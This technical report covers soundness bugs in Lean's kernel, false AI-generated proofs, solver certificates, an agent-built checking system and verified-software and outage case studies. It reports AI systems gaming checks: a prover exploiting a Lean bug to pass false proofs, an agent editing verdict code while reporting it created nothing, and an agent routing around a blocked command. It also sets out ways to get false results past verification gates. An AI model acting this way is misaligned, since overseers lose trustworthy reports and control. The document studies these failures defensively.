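The second bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture states that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It had no unfinished steps and used no axioms, and both Lean's kernel and the separate kernel nanoda accepted it.

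On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to their postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug concerned types that contain other types, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle the list. If a type took a parameter that none of its contents used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked it and an attacker could put an invalid expression there. Lean's front end, which translates source text for the kernel, does catch the invalid expression. Only a metaprogram that sends the definition straight to the kernel can bypass the front end, so a mathematician is very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident.

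Kumar had a commercial reason to publicize the weakness. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the "disproof" was part of the launch of a company that uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar helped write.

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warned security engineers about a bug in Lean's kernel and demonstrated it with a proof that 0 = 1. A malicious library could use the bug to bring a false theorem into a project whose own authors are honest. Some certification schemes for critical systems require formal proofs at their highest levels, and Brossard advised anyone who uses Lean for such work to re-check existing proofs with a repaired kernel. Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable version of Lean had the fix, but *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) dates the repaired version to 28 July.

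Brossard also quotes de Moura's reaction: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura thinks AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in de Moura's earlier essay that a proof cannot be gamed. The claim may hold for Lean's logic, since the postmortem describes the fault as an implementation mistake, but a proposer only has to get past the implementation.

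### More bugs in August and September

The next release confirmed the prediction. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth possible one. In September Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more, found with the company's internal models. The notes in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe their causes and which other checkers they affected:

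| What went wrong | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer to whether two expressions are equal depended on which questions it had answered before | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| When the kernel could not work out whether something was a proof, it assumed that it was not, and so skipped a safety check | nanoda had the same bug; lean4lean is believed not to |
| A counter that tracks which data are still in use could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime software were safe |

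The first of these came from a shortcut meant to save time. The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found to be equal. If it had matched *A* with *B* and *B* with *C*, it treated *A* and *C* as equal without comparing them. Because the kernel's equality test misses some true equalities, the shortcut accepted some pairs that a direct comparison would have rejected, and a carefully built proof could use the difference to derive a contradiction.

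The third bug was in the memory management of the software that the kernel runs on, not in the kernel's reasoning, so that software also belongs to the trusted computing base. So does GMP, the library Lean uses to calculate with large numbers. By default, Lean no longer builds with old versions of GMP, because their bugs can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

The developers also added checks that don't correspond to any known bug. For instance, the kernel now checks the types of the rules it generates. Such a check can stop an attack that relies on a bug nobody has found.

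### Faults outside the kernel

Two other widely discussed false proofs in Lean did not involve the kernel's logic. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the company's engineers found the underlying fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review.

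Lean can carry out a calculation by following the logical definitions step by step or by running the compiled program, which is much faster. The two methods gave different answers for one function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the starting position was extremely large, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled program returned the whole text. Someone who used both methods could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one.

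A proof can use the compiled answer only with an extra axiom that the compiler can be trusted, and Lean shows this axiom when it lists what a theorem depends on. The fault therefore could not affect a proof that uses only the three standard axioms, such as Alpöge's. Lean's developers had fixed the memory error about three hours after the report, and the disagreement between the two answers after five days.

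The other case dates from May 2025, when users examined proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found at least three that were wrong. One was for a problem in the miniF2F benchmark and two were for university competition problems (Rute, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*). The model had found a combination of ordinary commands that made an old version of Lean stop processing a theorem without showing an error. DeepSeek's software treated the absence of errors as success, although the theorem had never reached the kernel.

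Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the fault to a command that left a gap in the proof without reporting it. Lean suppresses further errors about such gaps because it should already have reported one. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called it a bad bug in the user interface but not a soundness bug, since Lean had not stored the theorem and no later proof could use it. The developers had already fixed the original case in newer versions, but Zhu found a variant that still triggered the bug in the current one, which they fixed within days.

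This distinction matters for the repair, but it would not have helped someone who relied on DeepSeek's results. One commonly recommended check, lean4checker, re-checks everything Lean has stored, and it found nothing wrong because the false theorem had not been stored. Another, listing the theorem's axioms, would have exposed the fault by failing with a message that no such theorem existed.

One participant in Rute's discussion argued that any model trained by reinforcement learning will use such an exploit if it stumbles on one, because training marks the proof as correct. On this view, laboratories should use the strictest available check during training, not only when they announce results. The exploit probably had little effect on DeepSeek's scores. *ProofGate*, a 2026 audit, found that all of the model's publicly released miniF2F proofs passed a kernel check.

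### How comparator isolates an untrusted proof

Lean's flexibility makes all these attacks easier. Code in a proof can change what the keyword `theorem` does, for example so that Lean accepts the text but records nothing. It can also read and write files while Lean processes it, and might alter Lean itself. Checking for error messages in the same session is therefore a weak test of a proof from an untrusted source.

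The recommended defence is comparator, the tool that matched Alpöge's theorem with the official statement. According to The Lean Language Reference, it works as follows:

1. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed environment from which the proof's code cannot reach the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data that contains no runnable code.
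4. Outside the sandbox, it checks the exported proof with Lean's kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

The user also gives comparator a list of permitted axioms. A proof that relies on the compiler would fail this check. A proof that never reached the kernel would also fail, because the export would not contain the theorem. Hulin's bug didn't affect comparator, because the malicious code has to run alongside the kernel and comparator keeps them apart.

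The Collatz bug affected comparator because the exported data still contains the invalid definition, and a kernel with the bug accepts it there too. Two of the five soundness bugs in the August list could get past comparator if it used only Lean's own kernel. Comparator can also run nanoda, but the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, turns it off. Anyone who copies that configuration to check an AI system's proofs relies on a single kernel.

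### Whether a false proof must fool every kernel

Many people in the Lean community answer worries about the kernel by pointing to the other kernels. Since different people wrote them, often in different programming languages, a false proof would have to exploit a mistake in each one to pass them all. According to presentation slides from Lean (2026), disagreements between two kernels also expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

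The Collatz "disproof" is a good test of this argument because it passed two kernels. Nanoda did not have the bug in Lean's kernel, so it checked the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped. But nanoda had a separate bug. When a proof took a field out of a record, nanoda did not check that the record was of the right type. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel skipped and nanoda wrongly accepted.

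Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's author had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version of nanoda rejected the proof. The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although the model may have seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

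This defence of the argument is reasonable, but a second kernel helps less against a deliberate search for faults than against accidents. Suppose that a random faulty proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each of two kernels, independently. Only one in a million would then pass both. A proposer that can study the kernels separately might need about 1,000 attempts to find a hole in each, or about 2,000 in total. It then has to combine the two exploits in one proof. This may be impossible for some pairs of bugs, but the Collatz bug made it easy, because the part that one kernel ignored could contain any exploit for the other.

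Kernels can also share a mistake. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the Collatz bug because the relevant part was a translation of the official code. In September nanoda accepted one of the same false proofs as Lean's kernel, and this time one exploit was enough. A different kernel caught most of the bugs known so far, so checking with several is still worthwhile, but kernels that share mistakes add less protection than independent ones would.

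The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that tests and compares kernels. At the end of November 2026 it had 36 entries, written in languages that include COBOL, Fortran and assembly. Some are the same program in two forms. The Arena gives each entry 97 invalid proofs. Lean's own kernel rejected all of them. In total, 27 entries accepted none, although several declined to judge some of the tests. The other nine each accepted at least one, and six of these accepted the same one.

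The Arena's tests only cover kinds of mistake that someone has already thought of, though most users would choose a kernel with a perfect score. Lean's kernel would have had a good record in early July too. The Arena is more useful for preventing old bugs from reappearing in new kernels, and for showing that extra checks take little computing time. Lean's kernel needs 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest entry needs 63 seconds.

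A proof that a kernel is correct, such as con-leche's, protects against mistakes nobody has thought of. No searcher, however capable, should therefore find a bug in con-leche's logic, although the software that compiles and runs it still has to work.

### A bet on the next false proof

Two practitioners, Max and Thomas, wrote the LessWrong post and have bet $256 on how serious the problem will become. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and the flaw still takes at least 48 hours to discover. The flaw could be a bug or a misleading formal statement.

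Max argues that companies are giving models an incentive to cheat by spending large sums on training them with Lean as the judge, and that models trained this way regularly learn to do so. Max adds that it isn't clear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them, or whether a model came across some while trying to earn its reward. A model that learned to deceive both the kernel and the systems that monitor it might also be good at deceiving people.

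Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would notice quickly. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, if someone writes the invalid definition from the Collatz "disproof" back out as ordinary source text, Lean immediately reports an error. Because the exported proof contains no runnable code, experts can safely load it and run many such tests.

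The Collatz case supports Thomas to some extent, since anyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it cheated, and so could Claude. But people had good reason to check that proof because its conclusion was so surprising. Thomas mainly worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof. Nobody can read 17 million lines, so experts would depend on automated tests for faults they already knew to look for. Experts might not examine a false proof at all if everyone expects its conclusion to be true and few people care about the project.

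### Certificates for solvers

Network analysers and program verifiers usually rely on a solver rather than a small kernel, and solvers are much larger programs. When an analyser checks that guests cannot reach the payroll server, it may use the solver to search for a packet that breaks the rule. If the solver finds one, it returns the packet, and anyone can confirm that the packet gets through. If the solver reports that no such packet exists, it returns nothing that anyone can check, even though this result lets a change take effect.

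A certificate gives people something to check. The solver returns a list of small steps that lead from the problem to a contradiction, and a simple program checks each step. Philipp explains LRAT, a widely used format for such certificates, with four clauses about two statements, *x* and *y*:

1. *x* or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

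No choice of true and false for *x* and *y* satisfies all four clauses. The certificate proves this in two steps:

| Step | New clause | Clauses to use | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *x* is true | 1, 2 | Suppose *x* is false. By clause 1, *y* must be true, but then clause 2 fails. So *x* is true. |
| 6 | A contradiction | 5, 3, 4 | By clause 5, *x* is true. By clause 3, *y* must be true, but then clause 4 fails. |

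The third column saves the checker from having to search for the clauses that justify each step, among what may be millions in a real problem. An LRAT checker only has to follow the list in order, so it can be small enough for people to prove it correct. A solver with a bug may fail to produce a valid certificate, but it can't make a correct checker accept a wrong answer.

### A system that trusts neither agents nor solvers

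Philipp's system applies this idea to several kinds of solver. AI agents write all the code and proofs, and a human reviews only the specifications. The agents extended the solvers z3 and clingo to produce certificates. For most certificate formats, they also wrote two checkers. They proved the first correct in Isabelle and verified the second, a faster Rust program, with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Different agents wrote the two checkers, and Isabelle and Verus rely on different kernels and solvers.

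The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust for the checkers, while the specifications a human has to read are about 2,500 lines in Isabelle and another 2,500 in the Rust copy. However, the trusted base also includes several thousand lines of code that read the input files. No human has reviewed this code, but the agents tested it in other ways.

Verus relies on z3, so a bug in z3 could have made Verus accept a faulty checker. To guard against this, Philipp had z3 produce a certificate for every answer it gave while Verus was verifying the checkers, then ran the checkers on those certificates. The Isabelle versions of the checkers do not depend on z3 or Verus, so the argument is not circular.

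The system certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them. The other 16 involved arithmetic on individual bits, for which the system has only one checker. The whole process took about 22 minutes, slightly less than Verus's own run on the same packages. This result is weak evidence about other programs, because three of the packages were the checkers themselves and the other 17 were small examples. An agent had written eight of those examples to explore the features of Verus that the certificates would need to cover.

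A certificate also guarantees only that the answer to the query is correct, and Verus may have translated the program into the wrong query. The system checks the last step of that translation but not the earlier ones. Philipp knows of three bugs in the earlier steps that let Verus approve a false claim about a program. In each case z3 answers the query correctly, so the system would certify the result. In the terms of the theory section, certificates cover only the solver's part of the first link.

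The check on the last step was wrong at first. Four of six independent reviews of its rules found faults, although the system had reported complete success each time. One reviewer found that two trusted programs interpreted the same symbol differently, and built a false proof that passed both. The agents' own tests had missed all of these faults. An independent reviewer planted 18 errors in another part of the system, and the agents' original tests missed 15.

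### Defects in widely used tools

While comparing their checkers with existing tools, the agents found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the proof checkers, drat-trim, read a number with a leading zero as base 8, so it confused two different statements and accepted a false certificate. Another accepted a final contradiction with no supporting steps. Proof checkers exist so that people don't have to trust solvers, but these defects would have let them confirm some wrong answers.

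Four of the solvers reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. Z3, which many program verifiers depend on, made this mistake on a simple problem about the size of a set of four numbers. None of these defects affected the queries that the system had certified, but they could have falsely assured someone using the same tools on other problems.

The fifth solver, Sundance, failed differently. It ignored commands to discard earlier assumptions, so it combined assumptions that were never meant to hold together and found a contradiction. Its certificate was a valid proof of a different problem from the one it had been given, and Philipp's own LRAT checker accepted it. A checker therefore has to read the original problem and confirm that the certificate refers to it, much as comparator does with a theorem's statement.

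Philipp reported the defects to the tools' developers on 18 November 2026, except for one in an abandoned solver and one already fixed in the latest version of the affected tool. Within three days, the developers of clasp, the solver inside clingo, had fixed both defects reported to them, and z3's developers had closed all three of their reports, two with a fix. Nobody had yet replied about drat-trim. Someone had already reported one of the defects to its project and proposed a repair.

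### Tests with planted defects

To find out whether an agent could get a false claim past the whole system, Philipp first asked agents to attack it and deceive the final check. Their safety training led them to refuse or stop. Before that, one had changed the code that prints the verdict, while its report stated that it had created nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed list of planted defects:

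| Kind of defect | Planted | Passed at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Fault in the last translation step | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden escape hatch | 4 | 2 |
| Vacuous test | 7 | 7 |
| Change to how the program reports its verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, including some of a kind that unverified checkers accept. The check on the translation step also worked. But 14 of the 17 defects aimed at the ordinary tools that enforce the process went undetected.

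Philipp identifies six gaps, all in these ordinary tools and procedures. The protection for frozen specifications covered only some ways of changing a file. The search for escape hatches had two gaps, missing certain files and certain ways of laying out the text. No tool looked for vacuous tests. The check on the translation step worked, but nothing forced anyone to run it. Nothing protected the code that prints the verdict, so a checker could correctly reject a certificate and still report that it had passed.

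The last gap is the most worrying, because a proof about a checker's reasoning doesn't help if the user sees a different answer. Philipp had seen a version of it in an earlier test, where swapping two commands at the end of a checker would make it print "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate, and Verus would still approve it. The agents extended the proof to cover those commands, but it cannot cover the step that writes text to the screen, so the system now freezes the files that do this.

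After the repairs, the system stopped every defect on the list. This is weaker evidence than the first result, since the agents had seen the list when they designed the repairs. Two new variants from an outside reviewer got past the first repair to the verdict code. The system's coordinating agent had also written the original list, so the test could only include attacks that this agent had thought of.

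An accident during the tests showed how easily an agent can get around such rules. While doing legitimate work, the coordinating agent tried to delete a leftover from one of the attacks, and a guard blocked the command. The agent then tried another command that the guard did not cover, and only a separate permission system stopped it. Philipp suggests moving the enforcement tools out of the agents' own account, which would protect better than a longer list of forbidden commands.

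### Harmful behaviour that the specification permits

Philipp describes one kind of attack that none of these tools would stop. The specification for the LRAT checker requires only that the checker never accept a wrong answer, so a checker could satisfy it while rejecting valid certificates whenever some hidden condition holds. If urgent security updates required those certificates for approval, whoever controlled the condition could block the updates. A checker could also send a copy of everything it reads to someone else. The proof of correctness would still hold, because neither behaviour makes the checker accept anything false.

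Philipp did not build either program, but the argument follows from what the specification requires. A stricter specification could close the first gap by also requiring the checker to accept every valid certificate. Closing the second would require specifying what information the checker may reveal, including through indirect signals such as its running time. Each addition deals with a danger that somebody has thought of. Whoever reviews the specification must look for others, and Philipp concedes that no tool can prove that the review is complete.

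Other AI agents assist with that review, and all of them use models from one family, nearly always Claude Opus 5.5. They work without seeing each other's results, but they may still miss the same faults. This matters less for the proofs, because different kernels and solvers check them. The specifications, the reviews and the trusted code that reads input files have no such independent check, so one agent's mistake may look right to all the others. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair, which would reduce the problem as long as the two families do not make the same mistakes.

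## The record in use: verified software, network checks and outages

Several research teams have searched for bugs in software that its developers had partly proved correct. They found almost none in the parts the proofs covered and a fair number just outside those parts. Network operators' own accounts of outages show that an existing check can fail to stop a harmful change because the checker has a bug or because the check comes too late.

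### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree on shared data even when some of them crash or messages get lost. The protocols that keep them in agreement are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16, none of them in the protocols:

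| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the solver crashed, a build tool reported that every program had passed |

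Most of the shim bugs came from a false assumption about the outside world. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer value. This violated the specification, which the servers satisfied only in the proof's model.

One bug in this group crashed a function that came from verified source code. Verdi's leading server ran out of stack memory while listing the requests missed by a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover how much memory the function used.

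The IronFleet specification bug matters most for agents that edit verified code. The server discarded duplicate requests, which can arise when a client gets no reply and retries, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the modified server still passed the verifier. An agent asked to simplify the server could make the same edit in good faith, and a bank that relied on the server might then make some payments twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

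To find such omissions, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may not require whatever the missing piece did. A developer has to choose which functions to test, and the search can be slow. To rediscover the omission, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts for one IronFleet function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third.

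The build-tool bug could occur without an attacker. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit version of the solver Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. The verifier then printed a normal report with no errors, followed by a notice that the solver had died. The build tool read only the first message, so it built programs that asserted something plainly false. Eight years later, DeepSeek's software had much the same bug, treating the absence of an error message as a proof.

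For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without proofs and counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each. They acknowledge that the comparison is only suggestive, because those systems are much larger and have far more users than the verified ones, which were research prototypes. Comparing the verified systems with each other gives better evidence, since IronFleet had the least unverified code and no shim bugs.

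### A verified compiler

An earlier study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), found the same pattern in compilers. The researchers wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

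One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs in the unproved part that first reads the C code. In one, CompCert compared −1 with 0 or 1 as if the numbers were unsigned. This turned −1 into the largest possible unsigned value, so the program gave the wrong answer.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that does not exist on the real chip. The assembler, the program that turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected it.

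After testing CompCert for about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no bugs in its middle stages, which rewrite programs to make them faster. The other compilers had many bugs in those stages. CompCert's main developer responded to reports of bugs elsewhere in the compiler by extending the proofs to some of the faulty code. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a mistranslation.

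### An AI-written zlib

The programmers in both studies were human experts. In 2026 ten AI agents converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved much of the result correct. The main theorem about the new version, lean-zip, is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

This guarantee is useful but narrow. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so the theorem alone doesn't show that lean-zip compresses anything or can read other programs' files. For that, users depend on lean-zip's other proofs and on its test suite, which the program passed, according to Lean. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, so it doesn't cover a malicious file that an attacker wrote by hand.

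kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program with such files. The blogger gave the code to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and the documentation, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran lean-zip about 105 million times in 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

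The search turned up two bugs. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. 64-bit numbers wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is 23. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then tries to read the whole file into them, overwriting whatever is next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug, which was in every version of Lean up to that of 11 April 2026.

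The other bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which none of lean-zip's theorems covered. This code uses the size stated in the file's header without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program try to allocate more memory than the machine has, and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the actual file.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, and the agent, unaware of the proofs, called it one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed. This is limited evidence for the proofs, because Lean's type system, which the agent credited, rules out most memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem. Fuzzers that detect crashes would also miss a file that decompresses to the wrong contents, the kind of error the main theorem excludes.

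### Why the bugs are at the edges

Some of this pattern is expected because, as Fonseca and colleagues put it, a verified component fails only if a mistake in the program coincides with a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, while a single mistake can make unverified code fail.

More surprisingly, the faulty parts of the three distributed systems typically amounted to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base. The researchers found no bugs in the operating systems or in the core of the verifiers, though they may have missed some because they concentrated on the systems' own source code. Still, it makes sense that code at the edges of these systems fails more often than an operating system that millions of people use, because each project had written its own shim and few people had ever run it.

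The unchecked size in lean-zip's archive code, for instance, is a beginner's mistake. A team with limited time would probably gain more from testing the code around the proofs than from checking the proofs again. Fonseca and colleagues built tools for such testing, which detect 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

### Cedar

Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds such testing into the development of Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what. An application sends Cedar each request, such as a user asking to read a document. Cedar allows the request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

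According to Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, there are two versions of the software. One is a model of 1,673 lines in Lean, which serves as the specification. The other is the Rust program that customers use, with 15,693 lines. The theorems are about the model. They state, for instance, that a request is denied if any "forbid" rule applies or if no "permit" rule does, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. No proof connects the model to the Rust program. Instead, the developers generate millions of random rules and requests every day, run both versions and compare the answers:

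| Part of Cedar | Proved about the Lean model | Tested in the Rust program | Bugs found by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on requests | The rules for allowing and denying | Same answers as the model | 6 |
| Validator, which checks a customer's rules for type errors | An accepted rule never causes a type error | Same answers as the model; no type errors in accepted rules | 7 |
| Reading and formatting rules | Nothing, as there is no model | Printing a rule and reading it back leaves it unchanged | 8 |

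The developers found another four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs, including one that could have made it run forever. They considered verifying the Rust code directly but judged that the available tools could not yet handle enough of the language. They also decided against running the Lean version in production, partly because few programmers know Lean and a fault in its compiler could have created security holes. The overflow in lean-zip suggests that the worry about the compiler was reasonable, although that bug was in the runtime.

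Cedar's specification comes partly from AWS's engineers, who wrote the model that defines what a rule means, and partly from each customer, who writes its own rules. Suppose a company has one rule that lets all staff read its documents and a second that forbids anyone but the owner from reading confidential ones. If the second rule misspells `owner` as `pwner`, it produces an error whenever Cedar evaluates it. Cedar ignores rules that produce errors, so all staff can read the confidential documents. All the theorems still hold, because a rule that produces an error doesn't count as one that applies. Cedar's validator would catch the misspelling, but only if the company runs it.

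Cedar can also compare two sets of rules. It translates both into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver to search for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If no such request exists, the sets are equivalent. If the solver finds one, the company can see what an edit would change before installing it, much as Clarify shows a network engineer a route that two filters treat differently. This would suit a company that lets an agent tidy up its rules, because the complete specification for that job is that every request gets the same decision as before. When Disselkoen and colleagues described the translator in 2024, they were still writing its Lean model.

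### Proofs about the code that runs

Two other projects have applied verification closer to the code that runs. Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, as it rewrites the code in Rust. Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where the team proves theorems about it. Disselkoen and colleagues had listed Aeneas among the tools not ready for Cedar. Two years later, slides from Lean describe it working on code that ordinary software engineers wrote without changing their style to make verification easier. The team has to update the proofs as engineers optimize the code for particular processors, and Son Ho of the SymCrypt team is quoted as saying that they verify code faster than they can write it.

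That report is encouraging, but it comes from the developers of the proof assistant, who have an interest in the project's success. The slides don't separate the functions that have proofs from those that the team only tests, or show who writes the specifications. Aeneas handles only safe Rust. It is also part of the trusted base, because if it translated the code incorrectly, the team would prove a theorem about a different program.

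The second project, SampCert, is part of an AWS service that lets companies analyse data without exposing individuals. The service adds random noise to each result, and people's privacy depends on the noise having exactly the right distribution. Programmers have got this wrong before, for example because of rounding in computer arithmetic. SampCert's developers proved in more than 12,000 lines of Lean that their noise generators are correct. The specification is a long-settled formula from probability theory, so it is less likely to differ from what was intended than a specification of a company's access rules. The deployed program is produced by a purpose-built translator, which people have to trust instead of Lean's compiler.

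### Facebook's audit tool

On 4 October 2021 Facebook's services went offline. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that engineers doing routine maintenance had issued a command to measure the spare capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands to prevent this kind of mistake, but a bug in the tool kept it from stopping the command.

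Nobody outside the company knows what the bug was. A Facebook spokesman declined to add anything when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool. The fault may have been in the checker's analysis, if it wrongly passed the command, or in the gate around the checker, if the command was correctly rejected but not blocked. Most of the defects that got past Philipp's system were of the second kind.

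A second automatic rule made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that browsers use to find Facebook. If one of these sites loses contact with the data centres, it withdraws itself from the internet's routing system, on the assumption that its own connection has failed. This is sensible when one site has a problem, because the others take over. When the backbone went down, every site correctly followed the rule and withdrew, which made Facebook unreachable. A verifier that checked the rule for a single site would have found nothing wrong with it.

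The repair took longer because the engineers' tools depended on the network that was down, and because the security of the buildings and routers slowed the people sent to fix the problem. Facebook considers that security worth the delay.

### Cloudflare's missing gate

On 18 November 2025, many websites that route their traffic through Cloudflare showed error pages from 11:20 UTC until about 14:30, in the company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a file that its software uses to tell human visitors from bots. A database query generates a new version of this file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its entire network at once.

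That morning engineers had changed the database's permissions so that users could see some previously hidden tables. The query did not specify a database, so it began to return duplicate entries, and the file more than doubled in size. Because the engineers were updating the database gradually, some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, so the staff suspected an attack.

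The file went through one check, after it had reached the servers. To run faster, their software reserved memory for at most 200 features, the traits it uses to recognize bots, and it compared each new file with this limit. The check correctly found that the file was too large, but the programmers had not written code to handle that result, so the software crashed. They had used a Rust function called `unwrap`, which extracts a value if there is one and otherwise stops the program. Rust's type checker accepts this because a program that stops cannot misuse memory, so the crash violated none of the type checker's guarantees.

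Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every visitor received a score of zero, which marks a visitor as a bot. Customers who had chosen to block bots therefore turned away people as well.

Cloudflare already had a much stricter process for new versions of its software than for configuration changes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes how each release goes first to the company's own employees, then to free users and then to a growing share of paying customers. If the measurements get worse at any stage, the system automatically restores the old version. Configuration changes skipped all of this and reached the whole network within seconds. On 5 December, another configuration change broke 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

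The company had in effect used the source of a change to decide what to check. One of its first resolutions after the outage was to treat the configuration files it generates as suspiciously as files from users. Necula had argued in 1997 that a signature identifies the source of code but does not show that the code is safe.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had extended gradual release to most internal configuration changes. When its servers receive a file they cannot read, they now keep using the previous one. If there is no previous one, they let traffic through without the bot check. A gate that examines a change in advance can reject it and leave everything as it was, but the designers of a check inside running software have to decide what happens when it fails. Cloudflare has also banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts. AI reviewers look for violations and refer them to people, although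 a fixed program could enforce a ban on one function name just as well.

Another outage, on 20 February 2026, came from a change meant to make the network safer. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new program that was supposed to remove customers' internet addresses at their request. The program requested a list of addresses with the flag `pending_delete` but gave the flag no value. The server treated the empty flag as absent and returned every address, and the program began to delete them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total.

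The change had passed code review and its tests, which covered what a customer would do by hand but not a program making the same changes unprompted. Tuber and Trumic plan to define the flag's type more strictly, which would have exposed the mistake. They also plan to add a monitor that halts any process that withdraws addresses too quickly, even if nobody foresaw the bug behind it.

These outages are evidence about gates, which can fail in the same ways whoever proposes the change. A maintenance command set off the first outage and a database query set off the one in November 2025, so neither tells us about AI proposers. An agent that makes many more changes than a human team would find gaps in the gates sooner.

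### Failures that nobody sees

Outage reports are also biased evidence of how well gates work, because companies write them only when something has gone wrong. Facebook's account omits how many harmful commands its audit tool had stopped in earlier years, so readers can't judge whether one failure is a good record or a poor one. Cedar's developers can count the bugs their tests caught, but not the ones that all their methods missed.

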